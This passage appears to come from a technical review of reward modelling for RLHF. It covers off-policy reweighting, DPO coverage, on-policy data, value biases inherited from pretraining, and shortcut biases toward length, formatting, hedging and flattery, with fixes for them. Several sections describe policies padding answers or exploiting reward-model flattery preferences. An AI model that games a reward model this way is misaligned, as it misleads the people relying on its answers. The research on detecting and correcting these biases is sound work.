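Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited data from the starting model may not solve coverage problems. Their argument applies to a misspecified reward model, meaning one that can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, whatever its parameters. Training finds the parameters that work best on the responses in the data, but other parameters would work better on the responses that the policy writes later.

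Suppose explanations improve with each worked example up to three and get worse after that, but the reward model can only represent quality as a straight-line function of the number of examples. If the starting model writes between one and three examples, the best line slopes upward. If the policy later writes between five and ten, the best line for its responses slopes downward. Millions more labels on the old responses would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise. A model flexible enough to represent the whole curve would avoid this problem if the data included enough responses across the full range of example counts.

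The most direct remedy is to collect labels on the new responses, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old pairs. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

weight = [π_new(chosen) / π_old(chosen)] × [π_new(rejected) / π_old(rejected)].

A pair counts nine times as much if both responses have become three times as likely since the start of training, and a quarter as much if both have become half as likely. With enough data, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the new policy, so training can find the right compromise for the new policy without new labels.

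In practice, the raw weights vary so widely that a few pairs could dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened them by raising each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 responses from the policy, over three stages. At each stage, they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

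An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% with the new method, averaged over three runs. Three other policies gained between 9 and 28 percentage points in single runs. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano labelled the pairs and judged the summaries instead, the new method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

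Much of the improvement seems to come from the change to the KL penalty. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new KL penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The last step of about 4 points is fairly small next to the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points in the main experiment. (Weakening the original KL penalty did not match the full method, so the benefit isn't just that the policy has more freedom to move.)

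Reweighting requires the old policy's probability for every response, which developers may not have for datasets pooled from many models. It also can't supply missing examples. If no pair contains an invented citation, reweighting won't teach the reward model to penalise one.

### Coverage without a separate reward model

DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, depends even more on coverage. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can guarantee a good result only if the data covers every policy it might produce. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs coverage only for policies within some KL divergence of the starting model, as long as the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits.

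The proof uses a case with three possible responses, A, B and C, where the starting model writes only A and B. Suppose the best policy would write A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and DPO's implied rewards for both are 0.01 points too low. The gap between them is still correct, so the loss on the pairs doesn't change. But with β = 0.1, the error multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.905, so A falls to 63% and B to 27%. The remaining 10% goes to C, which no labeller has judged and which may be terrible.

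Reinforcement learning would correct this because it samples from the policy during training, and the KL penalty would be very large as soon as the policy wrote C. Song and colleagues modified DPO by adding a KL penalty on the policy's own responses, and tested it on summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence from the starting model fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The extra responses required no labels, so this version still needed no reward model.

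### Collecting data near the current policy

Developers can improve coverage by labelling on-policy data, meaning responses from the policy they are training. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argued that a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the most advanced models.

Under Tang and colleagues' bound for a separate reward model, collecting more labels can reduce the model's error on its training data. Labels on responses closer to the policy's can also reduce the coverage coefficient that multiplies this error. The theory doesn't provide a rule for how many labels to collect or how to divide them between old and new responses.

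Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, derive a more specific result for DPO training in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, a labeller judges them, and DPO updates the policy. If the batch is large enough, the update brings the policy closer to the best one. The next batch then covers the best policy's responses better, so its labels are more informative and the improvement compounds.

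Three quantities determine how many labels this takes: C, a version of the coverage coefficient for the starting model; R, a limit on how far the best policy's parameters can be from the starting ones; and ε, the remaining error developers will accept. Ignoring constants and minor factors, training on the starting model's responses alone needs about C / ε² labels, while on-policy training needs about the larger of C × log(R / ε) and R² / ε². With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, training on the starting model's responses alone needs about 1,000,000 labels and on-policy training needs about 39,000. Each on-policy batch still needs roughly 10,000 labels, because the guarantee of steady improvement does not hold for smaller batches.

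Kim and colleagues also prove that a mixture can work better than purely on-policy data. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half from a fixed set of prompts and responses chosen to vary as widely as possible in their features. With this mixture, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. The proofs assume a simplified policy that is linear in known features, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a labeller who reports those preferences accurately. If the labeller is biased, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead.

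The experiments tested on-policy training without the special mixture. On summarisation, DPO on a fixed set of the starting model's responses stopped improving after one pass and then got worse, while training on fresh responses kept improving over five rounds. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three passes over fixed data raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, from 32.0% to 41.3%, compared with 45.4% after three rounds with fresh responses.

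*CroCo* (2026) found a similar advantage in a multilingual experiment with DPO. EuroLLM-9B beat its baseline in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on aya-3B's responses instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than their quality, although changing the model can also change their quality and variety.

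A human or model judge has to label fresh responses during training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise, in which developers generate one batch of responses from the current policy before training starts or resumes and mix it with existing data.

### When on-policy data is worse

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the benefit of on-policy data depends on the model. They trained several models with DPO, either on the existing responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, or on the model's own responses to the same prompts. One preference model labelled all the pairs for consistency. The table shows the change in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round of training.

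| Model at the start of the round | Existing responses (points) | Own responses (points) | Comparisons won by own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on existing responses | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the existing ones. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses at first, but four times as much after a round on the existing data. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own responses.

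Sun and colleagues explain this pattern with two stages. A model that rarely writes good responses first needs varied examples that show what people prefer. Once it can write good responses itself, it benefits more from high-quality pairs. To separate these effects from the effect of who wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the existing pairs but less varied. In the first round, these pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the more varied data. In the second round, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the more varied data. Zephyr's own responses added more in that round, 12.5 points, but without the adjustment for length the two final models had almost the same win rate.

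Coverage helps to explain these results. A policy's own responses cover what it writes now, but the training data must also cover the better responses it should learn to write. If a weak policy writes a good answer 1% of the time, only about 2% of the pairs it generates will contain one, and the rest will compare two poor answers. A varied dataset from stronger models can fill this gap. The first batch in the theory by Kim and colleagues has a similar purpose, so it must be large enough to include some of the responses that the starting model rarely writes.

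The last column of the table shows a simple test for choosing between on-policy and existing data. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the policy's responses with two from the existing dataset. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, Sun and colleagues recommend on-policy data. Otherwise, they recommend the existing data. The test also gave the right choice for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, for which existing responses worked better throughout.

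The test has failed in other cases. After Zephyr had trained for a round on its own responses, its responses won 58% of the comparisons, but training on existing data still improved it more (8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for its own responses). SLiC-HF also trains directly on pairs. When Llama-3 was trained with it for a round on its own responses, as the test indicated it should be, its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

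These experiments varied the data used to train a policy directly, and did not train a new reward model on either kind of data. A weak policy's poor answers may be more useful for training a separate reward model, because that model has to score such answers during the policy's training. The reward model also needs examples of better answers, or it may fail to score them correctly when the policy begins to write them. Researchers don't yet know what mixture of the policy's current responses and more varied ones trains the best reward model.

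## Values inherited from the starting language model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so many of the patterns it uses to score unfamiliar text come from the web text and example answers that the language model was trained on. The scoring layer that developers add has only a few thousand parameters in a model with 8 billion.

Some of the inherited patterns resemble values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words such as "freedom", and the Gemma-based models to words such as "love".

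In an earlier study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues gave open reward models matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Every model scored the left-leaning ones higher overall. The researchers then trained reward models on true and false statements, after removing the explicitly political examples they found. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also favoured the left-leaning statements. The bias could have come from the starting models or from subtler patterns in the data, and the study did not settle which.

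### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a method called exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the response. That vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer from best to worst, so nobody has to guess in advance which words to test.

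They applied the method to ten open reward models. The same developer had trained two of these on the same preference data, starting one from Gemma and the other from Llama. Variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" filled the top of the Gemma-based model's list. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, with "imagination" and "opportunity" also near the top. The bottom of the Gemma-based model's list was mostly slurs and words for violence, while the bottom of the Llama-based model's list was mostly fragments of computer code.

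On its own, the starting model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely the ten rankings agreed. That figure probably overstates its influence. Of the ten models, the three highest on the RewardBench leaderboard were all among the four based on Gemma, so starting model and leaderboard position overlap. In a regression that included both, leaderboard position had a coefficient of 0.69 and starting model only 0.05.

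Reward models' scores for common words may also reflect pretraining. Language models learn to give frequent words a high probability, but frequency alone doesn't make a word a better answer. Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative the words were, and eight of the ten reward models still scored more frequent words higher as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. Five did so for "greatest" and two for "best."

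### Agency and communion

The 2026 study replaced these impressions with measurements of ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. It used a dictionary that psychologists had built to study two broad kinds of human concern, agency and communion. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships with other people, with words such as "family" and "friendship". The researchers expanded the dictionary's word stems by hand into 963 words and used the nouns for this comparison.

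The researchers also wrote 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, and the wording varied in three places: the adjective ("greatest", "best", "most good"), the scope ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a single word. Different reward models use different scales, so they compared the words' ranks instead of their scores.

On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, which suggests that the scores depended on the question and not just on the words. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed bell curves, a randomly chosen result from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

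On average, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model, but by a smaller margin for the Llama-based one. The Gemma-based model averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based model averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues repeated the test with a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, this difference clearly reversed only for care. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both the "best thing" and "worst thing" questions, so the authority result may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly.

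These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the starting model because the ten models also differed in size and in how they were trained. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones had between 3 and 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the language models

If reward models inherit the difference, the language models they started from should already show it. Christian and colleagues put the same questions to small Llama and Gemma models and recorded the next-token probability of each of the 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on the negative questions. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

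The researchers then turned the difference between the two language models into a reward model. The idea comes from the equation behind DPO, which recovers a reward from the probabilities of a trained policy and its starting model. Any two language models can take these roles. If Gemma is the starting model and Llama the trained policy, the implied reward for a word is proportional to log(q / p), plus a constant for the prompt, where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's.

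The raw ratio gives too much importance to words that neither model would ever say. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the word's average probability:

implicit reward score = ½ (p + q) × log(q / p).

The probabilities in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Answer | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | log(q / p) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
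| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Stray code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The code fragment would be the best answer by the raw ratio, but the weighting reduces its score almost to zero. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, the weighted score ranked those ten words highest.

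Among the more than 85,000 tokens shared by the real Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark for bold text. The bold mark and several word fragments near the top show that the score also reflects differences in style. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally widened as the models got larger.

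### Training on identical data

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same preference pairs, loss and settings. One pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from an earlier Skywork dataset. The researchers saved the models every 1,000 steps and ranked the agency and communion words each time.

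The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then held steady until training ended at step 9,578. The largest changes in word rankings were consistent with this narrowing. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy".

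Further experiments used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. That amount was not enough for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. A reward model built on it favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one and still differed from the Llama-based model after 106,000 pairs. With the Skywork data, the Qwen gap did not narrow at all during training.

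Christian and colleagues found a large gap even in two published reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But those models were trained with a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would be too few to remove the gap with the ordinary loss.

The gap may persist because few labelled pairs bear on whether love is greater than freedom, but the paper leaves the mechanism to future work. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This may also have helped preserve the gap by keeping the reward models closer to their starting point than full training would. The training curve comes from a single question and from models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, and no one appears to have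 repeated the controlled comparison with larger reward models.

The reward models in the controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so they inherited whatever that tuning had added as well as the effects of pretraining, the source named in the paper's title. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama and Qwen models expressed through each stage of later training. Fine-tuning on example answers generally established those values, and preference training rarely changed them afterwards. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed on agency and communion, so pretraining is a likely origin of that gap, but the example answers may matter more for other values.

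### From single words to full responses

People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and a reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" on that question may show no such preference when it compares two long answers about a career decision. The 2025 study also searched for longer high-scoring answers by starting from placeholder text and repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The best two- and three-token answers it found featured "LOVE" and "LIFE" in bold. But these searches used only one Gemma-based model, so they can't show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama persists in longer text.

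Two studies of full-length responses found that reward models are sensitive to which language model wrote the text. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models with different starting models rank them. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own starting model, or a closely related one, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held when they grouped the reward models by training data.

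In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how much more predictable each of 4,800 responses was to one language model than to a panel of others, and correlated this difference with the response's reward. They repeated this for ten language models and five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Because the correlations could be positive or negative, these averages don't show whether a reward model favours its own family. Both studies concern a language model's recognisable way of writing, which could differ between families even if their values did not.

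### Whether the policy inherits the bias too

Christian and colleagues argue that the bias will reach the finished chatbot because training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but they did not train a policy to test this. The argument is strongest when the policy and the reward model share a starting model, since the KL penalty then preserves the policy's original bias and the reward can add to it. Suppose a Gemma-based policy initially answers "love" four times as often as "freedom", and a Gemma-based reward model adds an unwarranted 0.1 points to "love". With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds by 2.7, from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

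Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence on trained policies in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained Qwen and Llama policies on two preference datasets, with both DPO and PPO. At intervals during training, they asked each policy what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated from the answers how much weight the policy gave to being informative and to being kind. Most of the change in these weights came in the first quarter of training. Qwen policies gave more weight to being informative than Llama policies throughout, with either dataset and either algorithm. The experiment shows the lasting influence of the policy's starting point, but it can't isolate the reward model's influence because all the PPO runs used the same reward model.

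*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge model's hidden preference can reach a policy through scores alone. The policy had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was built from the same language model and given a favourite animal through a prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The policy never saw the animal's name. Kim and Choi compared this policy with a second one whose judge favoured a different animal.

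The preference transferred to the policy in 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge, text type and animals. The effects were small. In one of the 17, the ratio between the policy's probabilities for "jerboa" and "badger" differed by about 7% between the two judges, and the animals that policies named hardly changed. When Kim and Choi used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those qualities appeared in the policy's answers. The preferences were deliberately implanted in a language-model judge, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about what an ordinary reward model would pass on.

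They detected no transfer from judges built on the other model family. This complicates the choice of a starting model, which also affects a reward model's benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues found that matching the reward model's lineage to the policy's can produce a better policy, but matching them may also help the two models' shared biases reinforce each other.

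## Shortcuts: length, formatting, confidence and flattery

Preference pairs can teach a reward model biases that its starting model did not have. A label records which answer someone chose, but not why. If people choose complete answers, and complete answers tend to be long, the labels will also partly match a preference for length. A shortcut is a surface feature, such as length or confident wording, that the reward model rewards because it was correlated with preference in the training data.

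### How a reward model learns to prefer length

Suppose labellers compare 1,000 pairs of answers and always choose the more complete one. In 650 pairs that answer is also the longer one, and in the other 350 the longer answer is padded. A reward model that measured only length would predict 65% of the labels correctly. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss favours this shortcut, because scoring the longer answer 0.62 points higher, the gap that corresponds to a 65% preference, lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.65 before the model has learned anything about completeness.

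A real network would learn something about completeness too. Suppose it recognises the more complete answer in half of the pairs, regardless of which answer is longer, and relies on length for the rest. The table compares it with a model that recognises completeness equally well but guesses at random on the rest.

| Pairs | Accuracy of the model that relies on length | Accuracy of the model that guesses |
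|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer (650) | 100% | 75% |
| Better answer is shorter (350) | 50% | 75% |
| All pairs | 82.5% | 75% |

Developers usually hold back some of their pairs for testing. The longer answer is better in about 65% of these too, so the first model again scores about 82.5%, higher than the model that ignores length. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut because the shortcut gives the right answer for most of the test pairs. If a policy then learns to pad its answers until the longer one in each pair is always worse, the first model's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 75%.

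A developer who already suspected length could find the problem by reporting the 350 pairs separately, but this check only works for features someone has thought of. A benchmark from another source may have its own shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) ran an automated search of RewardBench 2 and found that, in one of the six subsets, length and formatting were the main features that revealed which response was the rejected one.

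In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a real dataset much like the invented one, made up of human comparisons between long answers to questions. The model predicted 61.5% of the labels correctly, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When they balanced the training pairs so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On technical questions with labels from upvotes, balancing reduced accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. Balancing also discards pairs, which may explain part of these losses.

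Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored each answer only by how close its length was to a target. The policy trained on this formula beat its starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT questions, against 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favour length, so the result also casts doubt on using them as judges.

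### A few hundred pairs can teach a formatting preference

A reward model can learn a formatting shortcut from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with a preference dataset of at most 71,600 pairs and removed the examples that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the formatting and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs whose responses differed only in formatting.

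| Share of added pairs | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest share in the table is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs have an unusually strong effect because only the formatting can explain their labels. The researchers had also removed any ordinary pairs in which a plain response beat a formatted one. The experiment therefore shows how little data can be enough under favourable conditions, but the signal in typical datasets is more mixed.

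A reward model can learn a consistent preference from a mixed signal in its training data. FsfairX, one of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, was trained on 700,000 pairs from public sources. Bold text appeared in 2.4% of the chosen responses and 1.7% of the rejected ones, so about 58% of the responses with bold text were chosen. In the matched pairs, FsfairX scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time.

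These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, but not how strong. A reward model that added 0.3 points for bold text would score the bold version higher in every matched pair, even though 0.3 points is about right if people choose the bold version 58% of the time. Checking whether the preference is too strong would require comparing the size of the score gap with how often people choose the bold version.

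Deleting the formatted examples can reduce formatting bias, but it can also make the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of their pairs to remove bold text and lists. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either, but its accuracy on the harder chat questions in the original RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Correcting other biases doesn't necessarily reduce formatting bias. After another team fine-tuned FsfairX on data designed to reduce several biases, its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

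### How far reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the preferences of reward models and people on five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They built 100 counterfactual pairs for each feature. A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, which reduces the risk that the scores reflect the rewriting itself. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

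The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, while random choices would disagree in about 50%. On jargon and vagueness, the models did worse than chance. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

Some of this disagreement comes from pairs on which people were also divided. The reported agreement rates imply that all three judges made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. The vagueness result is therefore stronger evidence of a fault in the reward models, although the paper's authors judged those pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

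The reward models and people preferred flattering versions at similar rates, but disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs. Matching the overall rate is a weak test, because a reward model can reward flattery where people dislike it and penalise it where they don't mind it. Language models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

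The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response contained jargon, that response had won 54.4% of the time, but people chose the response with jargon in only 20.9% of the counterfactual pairs. This is probably because technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany expertise, whereas the rewritten answers added the terms without adding expertise.

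To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the feature and added the feature to the rejected response. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary examples for structure and jargon. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery, though both increases are within the margin of error. The models already matched people well on structure, so the method had no obvious reason to help there.

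### Five reward models and questions with known answers

Human judgements are noisy, so Fein and colleagues tested for shortcuts using questions with known answers. This let them change how an answer was presented while keeping it correct. They studied three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

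To test the effect of length, they used school maths problems. Each problem had a short correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length, and a padded version of the correct solution that was nearly three times as long. A person might reasonably prefer the short correct solution to the padded one, but both should score higher than the wrong one. The table shows how often each correct version did, and its last column gives the result for padded solutions after the correction described below.

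| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Padded solution wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it did well when the correct one was longer. The four newer models, whose developers had selected data to discourage verbosity, were biased toward shorter solutions. AllenAI's model lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was padded. A policy trained on these newer models' scores could learn to give a short wrong answer instead of a long correct one.

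To test hedging, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. They argue that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The DeBERTa model lost 9 points and the others lost 23 to 31. On maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model chose the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time.

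The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the larger Qwen-based Skywork model scored the direct form of the correct answer higher than the hedged form in 99.8% of cases where it could identify that answer, and in 98.7% of cases where it could not.

The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers moved the correct answer to each position from A to D. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and the questions. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, the DeBERTa model did better if the correct one came last, and the newer models generally did better if it came first. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the gap was 24 points on maths problems but zero on the BigBench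 collection of reasoning tasks.

To test for flattery, the researchers used only questions that the reward model could already answer correctly, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still scored agreement higher in 24% to 63% of cases. AllenAI's model scored agreement higher for 99.6% of correct suggestions, but also for 58% of incorrect ones.

The fifth bias was sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models, discussed in the previous section. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Even the two built on Llama had their strongest positive correlation with this Qwen model, so belonging to the same model family doesn't fully explain the effect. But the comparison didn't hold quality constant, so text in the style of a capable model may have scored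 higher partly because it was better.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. Their method relies on the common finding that a simple concept often corresponds to a direction in a language model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. The correction for hedging has four steps.

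1. Run several hundred pairs of hedged and direct answers through the reward model. For each answer, record the final layer's activations at the last token, just before the scoring layer.
2. Average the activations of the hedged answers, subtract the average for the direct answers, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents hedging.
3. For any new response with activations h, measure how far h extends along p and subtract that part:

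   h_new = h − (p · h) p.

4. Apply the original scoring layer to h_new.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a reward model has only two activations and its score is the first minus the second. Suppose also that the activations for the average hedged answer differ from those for the average direct one by (6, 8). Dividing this difference by its length, 10, gives p = (0.6, 0.8).

| Response | Activations | Score | Activations after removal | New score |
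|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | (10, 0) | 10 | (6.4, −4.8) | 11.2 |
| Correct, hedged | (16, 8) | 8 | (6.4, −4.8) | 11.2 |
| Wrong, direct | (9, 0) | 9 | (5.8, −4.3) | 10.1 |

Hedging originally made the correct answer score lower than the wrong one. With the hedging direction removed, the hedged and unhedged versions of the correct answer get the same score, and both score higher than the wrong answer. The correction is only approximate in practice, because real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and hedging doesn't shift every answer by exactly the same amount.

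It worked well for hedging. The average accuracy penalty had been as high as 31 points, and it was now between −4 and 2 points in every model. The larger Qwen-based Skywork model now preferred the direct form of a correct MMLU answer 69.6% of the time when it could identify that answer, but only 49.7% when it could not. Without the general preference for confidence, the scores depended more on whether the model could answer the question.

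The correction also narrowed the length gap in all five models, although the improvement for the Llama-based Skywork model was small and not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on padded solutions fell to about chance, showing that much of its earlier accuracy had come from length. Correcting position bias required a separate direction for each answer position, and the results were mixed. On multiple-choice maths questions, the spread in accuracy fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model but hardly changed for the Llama-based Skywork model.

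Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and measured how well a reward model's preference for high ratings correlated with its ability to answer the question. Removing the whole component along the direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. Removing half of the component left the Llama-based model's correlation unchanged.

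The method did not work well for flattery. On BigBench, the correction made the larger Qwen-based Skywork model less likely to accept a wrong suggestion on questions it got right by itself (from 36.5% to 16.0%), but also less likely to accept a correct suggestion on questions it got wrong by itself (from 57.0% to 16.8%). The direction seems to represent agreement in general, and a simple classifier could not cleanly separate harmful from helpful agreement in any of the models. Sensitivity to model style was also hard to isolate, and Fein and colleagues argue that no single correction of this kind would remove it.

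The corrections barely reduced general accuracy. The average score on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction, 69.3% after the length correction, and 70.1% after the hedging correction. The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems. The length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. Accuracy with the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

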